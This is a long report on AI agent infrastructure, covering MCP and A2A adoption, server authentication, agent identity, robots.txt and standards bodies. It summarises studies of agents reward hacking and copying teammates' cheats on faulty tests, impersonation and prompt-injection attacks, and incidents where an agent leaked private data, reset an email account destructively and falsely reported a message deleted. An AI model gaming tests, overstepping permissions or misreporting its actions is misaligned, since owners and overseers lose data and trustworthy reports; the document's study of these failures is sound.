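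The rules kept the record accurate whether or not agents believed the false report, but they couldn't stop agents from wasting effort on it. The report was about a load of ore that didn't exist. Agents that believed it together wasted roughly 900 attempts in each run, while agents set to distrust its source wasted none. Likewise, a bank could refuse every payment above $200, but that wouldn't stop a badly made shopping agent from spending all week trying to buy a $2,000 printer.

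In a separate experiment, Marsden and colleagues kept the agents the same and changed one rule in a tribunal that investigated sabotage. The new rule let the tribunal tell whether a warning about a damaged mine had appeared suddenly or been there for a long time. False accusations fell from 44 to 4 in 107 cases, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75. But no agent in either experiment was rewarded for finding a way around the rules, which a fraudster would try to do.

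### Cheating that spreads

Connecting agents can also create harm that didn't exist when they worked alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions banned writing code just to pass particular tests and allowed agents to give up and report the problem. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

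Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) cheated anyway. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying: acceptance may act as permission, and the cheating code gives other agents a method that works even if someone has marked it as wrong.

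Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, if they came early. In teams with one cheat that the system had neither accepted nor rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one warning, and 2 of 80 after two. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Similar effects appeared in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first effects of one planted cheater appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% where honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit of cheating doesn't always last.

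The choice of model made at least as much difference as any of these rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% when it could see one such cheat. Choosing the right model would have solved the problem here, but it may not elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

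Agent infrastructure could reduce or worsen this kind of contagion. An incident-reporting system that sent every agent the full text of an exploit might teach some of them to use it. Vaid recommends checking work with hidden tests before the system accepts it, and getting warnings to the team before then. Hiding rejected cheats from other agents might also help, but nobody tried it in these experiments.

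### What a decisive experiment would look like

These experiments leave different gaps, so their results don't add up to one estimate of how much infrastructure matters:

| Study | Varied rules and models together? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Han | Yes, in part | Only simulated agents lied strategically |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Yes, but with similar models | The enforcer and the researchers looked for the same patterns |
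| Chupilkin | Yes | A tiny market with no fraud |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Yes | Perfect enforcement in simple games |
| Marsden and colleagues | No, each separately | No agent had a reason to evade the rules |
| Vaid | In some experiments | Programming problems with one faulty test |

As with the roundabout figures, the results also assume nearly full adoption, because the researchers controlled the whole system.

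A better experiment could simulate a large market in which agents from several companies buy printers and some of the merchants' agents would earn more by cheating. The researchers would compare an older model with a newer one under three conditions: no shared rules, a working registry and escrow service, and a broken version of both that kept the same steps. They would also vary the share of merchants using the system, perhaps from 25% to 100%, and let agents go to an ordinary website instead.

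The dishonest agents would need time to learn how to get around the system. The researchers would also need to measure harm separately from the system's own alarms, which they can do in a simulation because they know which parcels were empty and how much each user lost. They should count losses to outsiders too, or they could mistake a successful cartel for cooperation.

Suppose the experiment produced these losses per 100 purchases:

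| | No shared rules | Working rules |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | $400 | $150 |
| Newer model | $200 | $100 |

The older model with rules loses $50 less than the newer model without them, so adding the rules helps more than upgrading the model. But each improvement saves less when the other is already in place. The rules save $250 with the older model but only $100 with the newer one, and upgrading the model saves $200 without rules but only $50 with them.

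Costs could reverse the ranking. If the rules cost $30 per 100 purchases and the newer model costs an extra $120, someone starting with the older model and no rules would gain $220 after costs from adding the rules and $80 from upgrading. If the rules cost $200 instead, adding them would gain only $50, so upgrading would be better. A positive crossover applies only to the set of rules and the upgrade being compared, and a different pair of models could give the opposite result.

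Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment as models improve. Rules that help an agent read and organise information may become less useful, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Escrow should stay useful for longer, because even an excellent buyer's agent can't make a dishonest merchant return the money.

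## Measurements and incidents in deployed systems

In the experiments, every agent used the system the researchers had built, but in deployment, companies choose whether to adopt a protocol and how carefully to run it. Researchers have counted how many leading agents support the main protocols and how often the servers behind those protocols have weaknesses. These counts don't measure how much harm the protocols have prevented. Measuring that would require comparing, for example, fraud per million purchases at shops before and after they began to require signed requests, alongside fraud at similar shops that changed nothing.

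### What 30 leading agents support

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues selected them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that could plan and act with little supervision. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent. Five worked mainly through a web browser or directly on a phone or computer, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

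| Documented feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP | 20 |
| Has a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Publishes a stable name and address ranges that websites can check | 7 |
| Supports A2A | 6 |
| Looks to websites like an ordinary Chrome user | 6 |
| Signs its requests | 1 |

All six agents that supported A2A were business platforms. The consumer products that might make purchases for someone had no documented support for it. MCP was much more common, perhaps because it immediately makes an agent more useful to its own user. Publishing an agent's name and addresses, by contrast, mainly helps websites.

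The researchers relied on public documents and didn't test the agents, so they may have missed features that the makers never described. Only four of the 30 companies gave substantive comments when asked to correct their entries. Support for a protocol also doesn't mean that it is used, and several companies that support MCP prefer to promote their own connections to other software.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its requests, but by October 2026 Meta was also signing some of the requests from its Muse agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that did not take part in the Web Bot Auth signing project: Browser Use, Skyvern, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. OpenAI therefore signed requests from ChatGPT Agent but not from Atlas.

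The index also supports the argument that counterparties can't judge an agent by how its maker built it. For 25 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. On the other hand, nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If one of those models becomes harder to trick, many agents improve at once without any action by merchants or registries, though a new flaw would spread just as widely.

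### MCP servers that anyone can use

A company that runs an MCP server needs some control over who can use it. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two internet-scanning search engines to look for such servers. They sent MCP's opening message to 28,715 candidates, and 7,973 gave a valid reply.

Of these live servers, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, meaning they didn't check who was calling. Another 29.00% required a fixed token or key, which works much like a password. The remaining 30.45% used OAuth.

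Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a figure that looks much worse. Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers in July 2026 and audited 414 of them, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. But a server without OAuth may still ask for a key. Padilla's discussion blurs this distinction by calling 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated" servers. The two studies are easier to compare when each measure has its own row:

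| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Tools open to anyone | 40.6% of 7,973 servers | 22.8% of the 464 servers found on 21 July |
| No OAuth | 69.6% of 7,973 servers | 91.8% of 414 audited servers |

Open tools were less common among Padilla's servers. The gap in the second row probably comes from how the servers were sampled. Padilla drew on 11 sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories where individual developers list their work. The audit also left out servers that rejected the first test messages, and a server that requires OAuth is more likely to reject them.

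Some open servers are harmless. A shop's server that only lists printers and their prices can be as public as the shop's website. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 of a company's records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server to be internal. An ordinary login, which MCP already supported, would have prevented the exposure.

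Some of the 640 servers in Padilla's sample posed a greater risk. Padilla counted 687 tools on them that required no credentials and whose names or descriptions indicated that they could run commands on the server's own computer. A stranger could use such a tool to take control of the machine.

OAuth doesn't make a server safe by itself. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of these flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common kind affected 96.6% of the servers and involved the automatic registration of new applications. Many MCP servers offer this because their operators can't know in advance which applications will connect.

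Those 119 servers were less than 5% of the OAuth servers in the study. The researchers could test only servers that let unfamiliar programs register themselves, and they dropped another 316 because strict company access controls blocked testing. Servers with such controls may well be safer, so the result doesn't mean that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed.

Part of the problem dates back to MCP's first version, released in November 2024, which didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone because developers mostly used the protocol for software on their own computers. The March 2025 version added OAuth, and later versions tightened the rules. But operators can still omit authentication, and according to Padilla, the quickest way to set up a server produces an open one. BGP, too, had begun to spread before security was added. For MCP, a safer default in the software that developers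 use might help more than another improvement to the specification.

### Servers that change under the same name

A server may change after a user has checked it and connected an agent to it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers listed, 8,900 had published more than one version, and 51.1% of those had changed their description, software packages or internet address between versions.

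For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description changed or the address moved to a different host. Many silent changes are probably harmless, because a rewritten description is enough to count as one. A new host matters more, because an agent that trusted the old server could start sending its user's data to a different computer without warning. This was possible for 370 servers (4.2%).

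Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent's software could distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record what each tool does. If a tool that used to add a printer to a basket started ordering it immediately, the registry would show no change.

Improving the model would do little about this, because an agent that sees the same name has no reason to suspect a new owner. Agent infrastructure built with existing technology would help, such as a registry that keeps every version of each tool's description, or software that asks the user before following a server to a new host.

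Servers can also disappear quickly, which makes it harder to build a record of their past behaviour. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. A good reputation is of little use once the server is gone, and the operator of a bad server can return at a new address.

A server's popularity is also a poor guide to its security. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for signs of security problems and found almost no correlation with the number of stars the code had received from users of GitHub, a code-sharing site. The most popular tenth had fewer serious warnings than the least popular tenth, but the second-least popular tenth had the most. In a sample that Kraishan checked by hand, only 56% of the scanner's warnings were correct.

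The same scan found no obvious case of "tool poisoning", in which someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Researchers have often demonstrated this attack, and the scanner could have missed disguised examples. Still, ordinary faults such as missing logins were far more common in the registry than the attacks that get the most attention.

### A file of rules that nobody has to follow

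Websites have a much older way to tell automated visitors what they may do. A site can publish a text file called robots.txt at a fixed address on its domain. A shop's file might contain this rule:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

The asterisk means the rules apply to all crawlers, which are programs that visit pages automatically. The second line is a request that they stay out of the checkout pages. A crawler that ignores the file still receives those pages like any other visitor, unless the site blocks it some other way.

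AI crawlers have a poor record of complying with robots.txt files. Kang and colleagues cite three studies that documented widespread violations by crawlers for language models. Wang and colleagues review earlier research with more mixed results, in which some AI crawlers followed the file in certain conditions and others ignored it altogether. Some violations may be accidental, because site owners often make mistakes in these files and crawlers sometimes misread them. A single compliance rate for all crawlers would therefore be a poor guide to how any one of them behaves.

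Companies also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. For six of the 30 agents in the index, the company clearly stated that its crawlers respect the file, while 16 agents had no clear statement about how they access websites. Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant, so rules for crawlers don't apply to it.

This argument has some merit. Site owners use robots.txt mainly to manage programs that copy pages in bulk, and an agent may open only the one page its user asked about. But site owners can't check which kind of visit they are getting. Cloudflare has also reported that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around blocks, which is harder to defend as the work of a personal assistant.

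Research that Kang and colleagues cite found that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively blocked AI crawlers. On the rest, robots.txt guides companies that want to comply, but nothing enforces it against those that don't.

### Recognising agents that don't identify themselves

A site that can't rely on agents to identify themselves can try to recognise them. Wang and colleagues built a test website where visitors booked a flight, went shopping and posted in a forum. Seven agents each made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers then trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

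The classifier used browser details, such as screen size and fonts, and behaviour, such as typing and scrolling. For example, people moved the pointer across the page before clicking, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the button. The scores below are F1 scores, which are 1 if the classifier labels every visit correctly and lower if it mislabels some.

| Information used | Tasks from the training data | A new task |
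|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The near-perfect scores depend on favourable conditions. Every agent in the test was also in the training data, and the classifier wasn't designed to identify agents outside that data. The agents ran on a small number of computers, none of which belonged to the students, so the browser details separated agents from people more easily than they would on a real website. None of the agents seemed to be trying to avoid detection.

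Small error rates matter on a busy site. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors a day, of whom 2,000 are agents, and its classifier catches every agent but also flags 1% of people. It would flag 980 people along with the 2,000 agents. If the shop blocked everyone it flagged, about a third of the blocked visitors would be people.

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents against the free blocking tools that Cloudflare offers to websites, and six of the seven still completed all their tasks. The exception was Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot and probably recognised because it identified itself. An agent that identifies itself may therefore be easier to block than one that doesn't, which would give its maker a reason to keep it anonymous.

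### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

Incidents show in more detail what went wrong, but they can't show how often such failures happen. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2026 test of six agents built with OpenClaw. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual computer and use email and Discord. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, and the paper describes 11 cases in which the agents failed. Because the researchers were looking for failures, this number is not a failure rate.

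In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent, Ash, refused to cooperate in the channel where the two had already talked, because the researcher's permanent account ID hadn't changed. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and the impostor was able to take over as its administrator.

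Conventional software could have prevented this by comparing the sender's permanent ID with the owner's before carrying out a dangerous command. But as Shapira and colleagues point out, that fix works on only one platform. An agent that also takes instructions by email and from other agents needs proof of identity that works across all these channels, such as the signed delegation tokens that South and colleagues proposed. A more capable model might have been more suspicious, but it still could not have reliably identified the sender from a display name.

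Agents also followed instructions from people who didn't pretend to be the owner. Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, then disclosed an email that included it.

A better agent should have noticed that the email and the number were the same secret. A rule that only the owner may read the owner's mail, enforced by software outside the model, would have worked even if the agent hadn't noticed. Shapira and colleagues think such failures are partly built into current agents, because a language model receives instructions and ordinary data as one stream of text. They don't expect proof of identity to solve this completely. The real owner could still ask an agent to read a web page containing someone else's hidden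 instructions.

In an encouraging example, also from the study, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move files. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later shared summaries of their work, Doug warned that the requests looked like an attempt to manipulate them, and Mira agreed to be more careful. This worked like a small, informal incident-reporting system. But agents could pass on harmful material in the same way. After an outsider persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules that the outsider could secretly edit, Ash shared those rules with another agent without being asked.

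### A request to delete one email

Ash also destroyed something its owner needed. A researcher who wasn't the owner told Ash a secret by email and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after some discussion it proposed resetting the whole email account, asked the researcher to confirm, and went ahead.

The reset removed the email software's setup from Ash's computer, so Ash could no longer use its email and the owner had to reinstall everything. But the message containing the secret was still on the email provider's server, although Ash reported that it was gone.

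Ash did ask for approval before acting, but it asked the wrong person. An oversight layer that sent destructive actions to the owner for approval would probably have stopped the reset, but such a layer has to know who the owner is. A better agent could have suggested that the researcher change the password, as Shapira and colleagues note. A working delete button would have made the reset unnecessary, and a backup would have made it easy to undo.

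The messages survived because the reset affected only Ash's computer. If Ash had been able to erase the provider's copies, the same mistake could have been permanent. The false report is a separate danger because an owner who trusted it would have believed the secret was gone. As with A2A's "completed" status, someone has to check a record that the agent doesn't write.

These deletions happened in a research deployment, where the owner lost some time and a working email setup. The same mistake in a company's customer database would do far more damage, but the remedies would be similar: limited permissions, approval from the right person and a backup that the agent can't reach.

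### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are in a dispute over an agent that did what its users wanted. The agent is part of Perplexity's Comet browser and can buy things on Amazon for a user. Campbell (2026) reports in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* that the two companies have been fighting in public since November 2025. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

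In March 2026 Amazon won a court order temporarily barring Perplexity's AI shopping agent from its site (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In their view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026).

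Later in August Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling covers only whether the ban applies during the lawsuit. A preliminary decision about hacking laws can't support Rijo's broader conclusion that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents.

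Amazon could have identified visits from Comet if Perplexity had signed the agent's requests. OpenAI was already using signatures for ChatGPT Agent, but Perplexity had little reason to adopt them while Amazon wanted to keep Comet out. Neither an agreement between the companies nor a clear law established what a site may do once an agent has identified itself, and a protocol for identifying agents can't settle that.

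A better agent would have addressed only some of Amazon's concerns. In 2025, security researchers found that text on malicious web pages could make Comet follow an attacker's commands. A more resistant model would reduce that risk, but it would not give Amazon a say in who shops on its site. Amazon could try to recognise Comet by its behaviour, but this could lock out some human customers.

It is also unclear how much harm there was to prevent. A customer who chose Comet and received the right product may have lost nothing. The appeals court said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

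The ruling also affects shops that run a separate channel for agents. Such a shop could have threatened legal action against companies whose agents used the ordinary website instead. For now, US hacking laws look like a weak basis for that threat when the agent acts at a user's request, so the shop will probably have to make its channel more attractive than the website.

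## Who has reasons to build it, and what has been standardised

Perplexity had little to gain from making its shopping agent easier for Amazon to recognise and block. Incentives like this help explain why companies build some kinds of agent infrastructure and neglect others. Chan analysed these incentives for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, to work out what governments might have to provide.

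### What companies gain by building

Companies have good reason to build tools that help users control agents, because people are more likely to pay for an agent they can restrain. Companies also gain when agents can deal with websites and one another. An agent that can buy a printer is worth more to its user than one that can only recommend it. Website owners already spend money blocking spam and automated copying, and now they also need to let useful agents through. Chan therefore expects companies to build most of this infrastructure without government help.

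Protection against system-wide failures is harder to sell, because few customers choose an agent for how well it protects other people's businesses. Suppose several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock. An attacker could hijack all of their agents by planting hidden instructions on one supplier's website. Agent companies could pool anonymised records of their agents' behaviour to detect such an attack early, and an emergency stop could suspend orders while someone investigated.

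Suppose shared monitoring would cost $1 million a year and prevent $5 million in losses, spread evenly across the customers of 100 agent companies. A company that paid for it alone would save its own customers only $50,000, so each company would rather the others paid. Competitors may also be reluctant to share their records. Chan still expects companies to do something, because a large failure could damage the whole industry's reputation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already arranged for leading AI companies to share some information.

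### Security, neutrality and interoperability

Companies may also build infrastructure that works badly, so Chan applies three tests to it. Infrastructure is secure if attackers can't easily disrupt it or extract information from it. It is neutral if it works well for every company's agents, and interoperable if it works with other systems that do the same job. A marketplace might fail the last test by making an agent's good reputation useless elsewhere, much as a business can't move its profile from Google Maps to Yelp.

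Chan is fairly optimistic about security because large technology companies depend on their reputations and customers demand better protection after a well-known failure. The history of MCP only partly supports this. Its developers soon added a login system, but many servers still don't use it.

Chan had reasons to expect problems with neutrality and interoperability but had seen no evidence of them. Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity's agent off its site is now some evidence about neutrality, but it is ambiguous because Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself.

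Chan recommends that governments monitor all three, for example by having consumer protection agencies test new agents and protocols. An agency could test neutrality by ordering the same printer through several companies' agents and comparing the prices, delays and refusals. The test accounts would need identical histories, to rule out legitimate reasons for unequal treatment.

### Official identity checks

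Chan finds a clear need for government only in providing access to the systems that verify official IDs. Suppose a shop's agent orders 500 printers on credit from a new supplier, and the supplier wants proof that the shop is a registered company. If the agent presents a government-signed digital ID, the supplier needs the government's public key to check it. A private contractor could write all the software, but only the government can provide its own key. This should cost little in countries that already have digital IDs.

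In Europe, access to the key may not be enough for an agent to make payments alone. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops identity standards, European financial institutions must accept the EU's digital identity wallets for customer authentication by November 2027. But the wallets are designed for a person to approve each payment, for instance with Face ID. An agent acting alone would also need proof of its user's permission, such as a delegation token or an AP2 mandate.

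### MCP and A2A under one foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Its founding projects were MCP, Block's agent software goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md format for giving instructions to coding agents. The Linux Foundation (2025) named eight platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

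A2A joined them in August 2026. Google had given the protocol to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A was moving to the more specialised foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services.

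The Agentic AI Foundation began with fewer than 40 members. On 22 October 2026 it announced that it had 305, including Ant Group, Royal Bank of Canada and NIST, the US standards institute (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Joining a foundation is much easier than changing a product, so membership is a better measure of interest than of use.

As Chan predicted, companies that profit when agents can use tools and exchange tasks wrote the protocols without a government ordering them to, released them for free and agreed on a shared host for them.

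Sharing a protocol saves a lot of work. If ten agent companies and ten shops build a separate connection for every pair, they need 100 connections. If they all adopt one protocol, they need 20 implementations, one for each company and shop. With three rival protocols, where every shop supports all three and every agent supports one, they need 40. Having a few rival protocols therefore still takes much less work than building separate connections, although the shops do most of it.

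### Slower work at the IETF, W3C and NIST

The IETF has moved more slowly. Its post *Agentic AI communications* (2026) describes an informal meeting on agents in Montreal that drew 125 people in person and about as many online. The post argues that a standard backed by many vendors usually spreads further than one from a single company. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, the IETF held a session on 18 March 2026 to map the work already under way at the IETF, the Linux Foundation, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and 3GPP, which sets mobile phone standards.

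In July, engineers from Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile proposed a new layer underneath MCP and A2A. It would keep track of a long task that involves several agents and a mixture of text, sound and video. If a traveller told an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, the new layer would carry the cancellation to the right companies. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records a non-binding show of hands:

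| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

More than three times as many people offered to work on documents as to implement the result. One participant asked why the developers of MCP and A2A, which already do much of this at scale, would rebuild their protocols on a new layer. The IETF chairs sent the question of scope back to the mailing list.

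The W3C has published the verifiable credentials standard, but its work on agents is at an earlier stage. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) summarises a meeting where the company Vouched demonstrated MCP-I, a proposed framework for agents' identity and delegation. The community group that held the meeting can develop ideas but can't issue official W3C standards. It bans AI agents from its mailing list so that every message comes from an identifiable person.

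Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than their agendas might suggest. Even within the IETF, each group takes a narrow part of the work. One is designing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but leaves identifying visitors and enforcing those preferences to others.

In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, help for open protocols, and research on agents' identity and security. NIST began by asking for information about agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April, and by inviting companies to listening sessions.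 This is close to the light-touch role that Chan recommends. But NIST also wants the initiative to cement American dominance in AI, an aim that the Chinese companies in the IETF discussions are unlikely to share.

### Where rivals remain

By December 2026 developers had largely settled on MCP for tools and A2A for communication between agents, according to *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), but identity and delegation still had many designs and no clear winner. Edwards compared downloads and programming activity with companies' announcements and found that the most heavily announced specifications were often not the most used. Web Bot Auth had the most downloads of any identity project, although it doesn't show whom an agent acts for. Edwards runs two identity companies, so he has an interest in presenting the contest as open, but standards groups also see it as open.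 The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* compares rival specifications by how they express a permission, protect it from theft and pass it along a chain of agents.

Identity may be harder to standardise because people want it for different reasons. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, lists four: assigning liability, serving agents more efficiently, keeping out attackers, and protecting businesses that depend on advertising or selling upgrades. A shop that wants to serve agents faster only needs to know that the visitor is an agent, while a merchant with an unpaid bill needs to identify a legal person. A standard that served all four purposes might carry far more information than most transactions require, which would add to the privacy risks of agent IDs.

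Discovery is also unsettled. An agent can fetch a merchant's A2A card only if it already knows the merchant's domain, so it still needs a way to find merchants. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes competing proposals to base agents' identities on domain names, and notes that the companies promoting them would profit from selling the names. GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, joined the Agentic AI Foundation in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The IETF deferred a proposed group on discovery in July, Forkast reported.

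For payments, Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* lists Google's AP2 and UCP, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from Stripe and OpenAI, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol, among others. Not all of these compete directly, because some handle different steps of a purchase, such as finding a product, authorising the payment, moving the money or settling disputes. But a small merchant may have to support several. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, warned in August against fragmented markets and dependence on one platform. It argued that the economics of identity and delegation deserve as much attention as their technical design.

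### Few efforts on response

If companies gain less from protecting the whole system, their standards should deal mostly with attribution and interaction. Sorting three lists by the functions in Chan and colleagues' catalogue gives these rough counts:

| List | Attribution | Interaction | Response | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten projects at the Agentic AI Foundation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
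| Twelve drafts related to the IETF proposal on agent communication | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven IETF groups and proposals | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first row uses the descriptions in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects*. The five interaction projects are MCP, A2A, two gateways that control agents' connections, and a sandbox for running AI software. The other five, such as an environment for training agents, help people build or instruct agents and fall outside the definition of agent infrastructure. The second row sorts the drafts in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* by title, including one that has since replaced another. A high number for interaction is expected there because the proposal is about communication.

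The third row covers the groups and proposals on identity, authorisation, signed requests and auditing (attribution), and on communication, discovery and collaboration (interaction). Of these, auditing is the closest to response. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session on tracing what agents do across several services. The IETF declined it on 6 July, but Flanagan reports that the session took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco.

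The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), on the same subject, aims to let an investigator reconstruct the whole chain from what a user wanted to what the agents did, including each delegation. It cites regulation as one reason to build such a system, which fits the idea that companies need outside pressure to build this kind of infrastructure. The records would help to explain a bad printer order but wouldn't stop or reverse it, and they could become useless if nobody knows who owned the agent. At the July meeting, a participant pointed out that agents' credentials expire and asked which group would keep a lasting record of their owners, but the IETF minutes record no answer.

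Work on response lags in these standards bodies, but weak incentives may not be the only cause. Chan's prediction covers only shared protections, such as monitoring across companies. An undo button helps the customer who pays for it, and a developer can build one without a common standard. Card networks already handle refunds under their own rules. Response may also come later because it depends on attribution. People can't report a faulty agent to the company responsible until they know which company that is.

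### Whether governments should act sooner

Chan thinks governments should mostly watch for now. If private infrastructure fails, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate the companies, or set up trusted institutions to provide what is missing.

The main argument for acting earlier is that a protocol becomes hard to replace once everyone depends on it, as happened with BGP. Chan's own examples from finance strengthen this argument. American regulators standardised the rules for halting share trading only after the 1987 crash, and the council that monitors risks across the financial system was created after the 2008 crisis. If governments wait for proof that shared protections are inadequate, that proof may come from a disaster. Hadfield's proposed public register of agents would be one way to act sooner.

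Chan replies that governments may lack the technical skill to build infrastructure, that people may avoid a government system for fear of surveillance or censorship, and that companies may lobby to weaken it. These are strong objections to a government designing its own version of A2A, but weaker ones to a rule that agent companies must agree on who can order an emergency stop, because the companies could still do the engineering.

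Others worry that standards will arrive too early and preserve poor designs. When the Agentic AI Foundation launched, one commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) thought MCP had not yet proved robust enough to be at the centre of a foundation. At the IETF in July, Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until someone had shown that agents could pass complicated permissions to one another safely. Developers of MCP and A2A similarly concluded in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* that standards should build on working implementations.

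Both main protocols are still changing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version of MCP as a break with the earlier standard. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 of A2A changed even simple labels, so a task once marked "working" is now marked "TASK_STATE_WORKING", which older software may not understand. Developers can therefore still correct early choices, which weakens the case for urgent government action on these two protocols. But every company that uses a protocol has to update its software after such a change, so corrections will become more expensive as adoption grows.

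Designs can also change faster than a standards body can respond. At the July meeting, a participant noted that MCP was about to remove sessions, its feature for linking a series of requests, just as the IETF was discussing a new session layer for agents.

### Open standards and large companies

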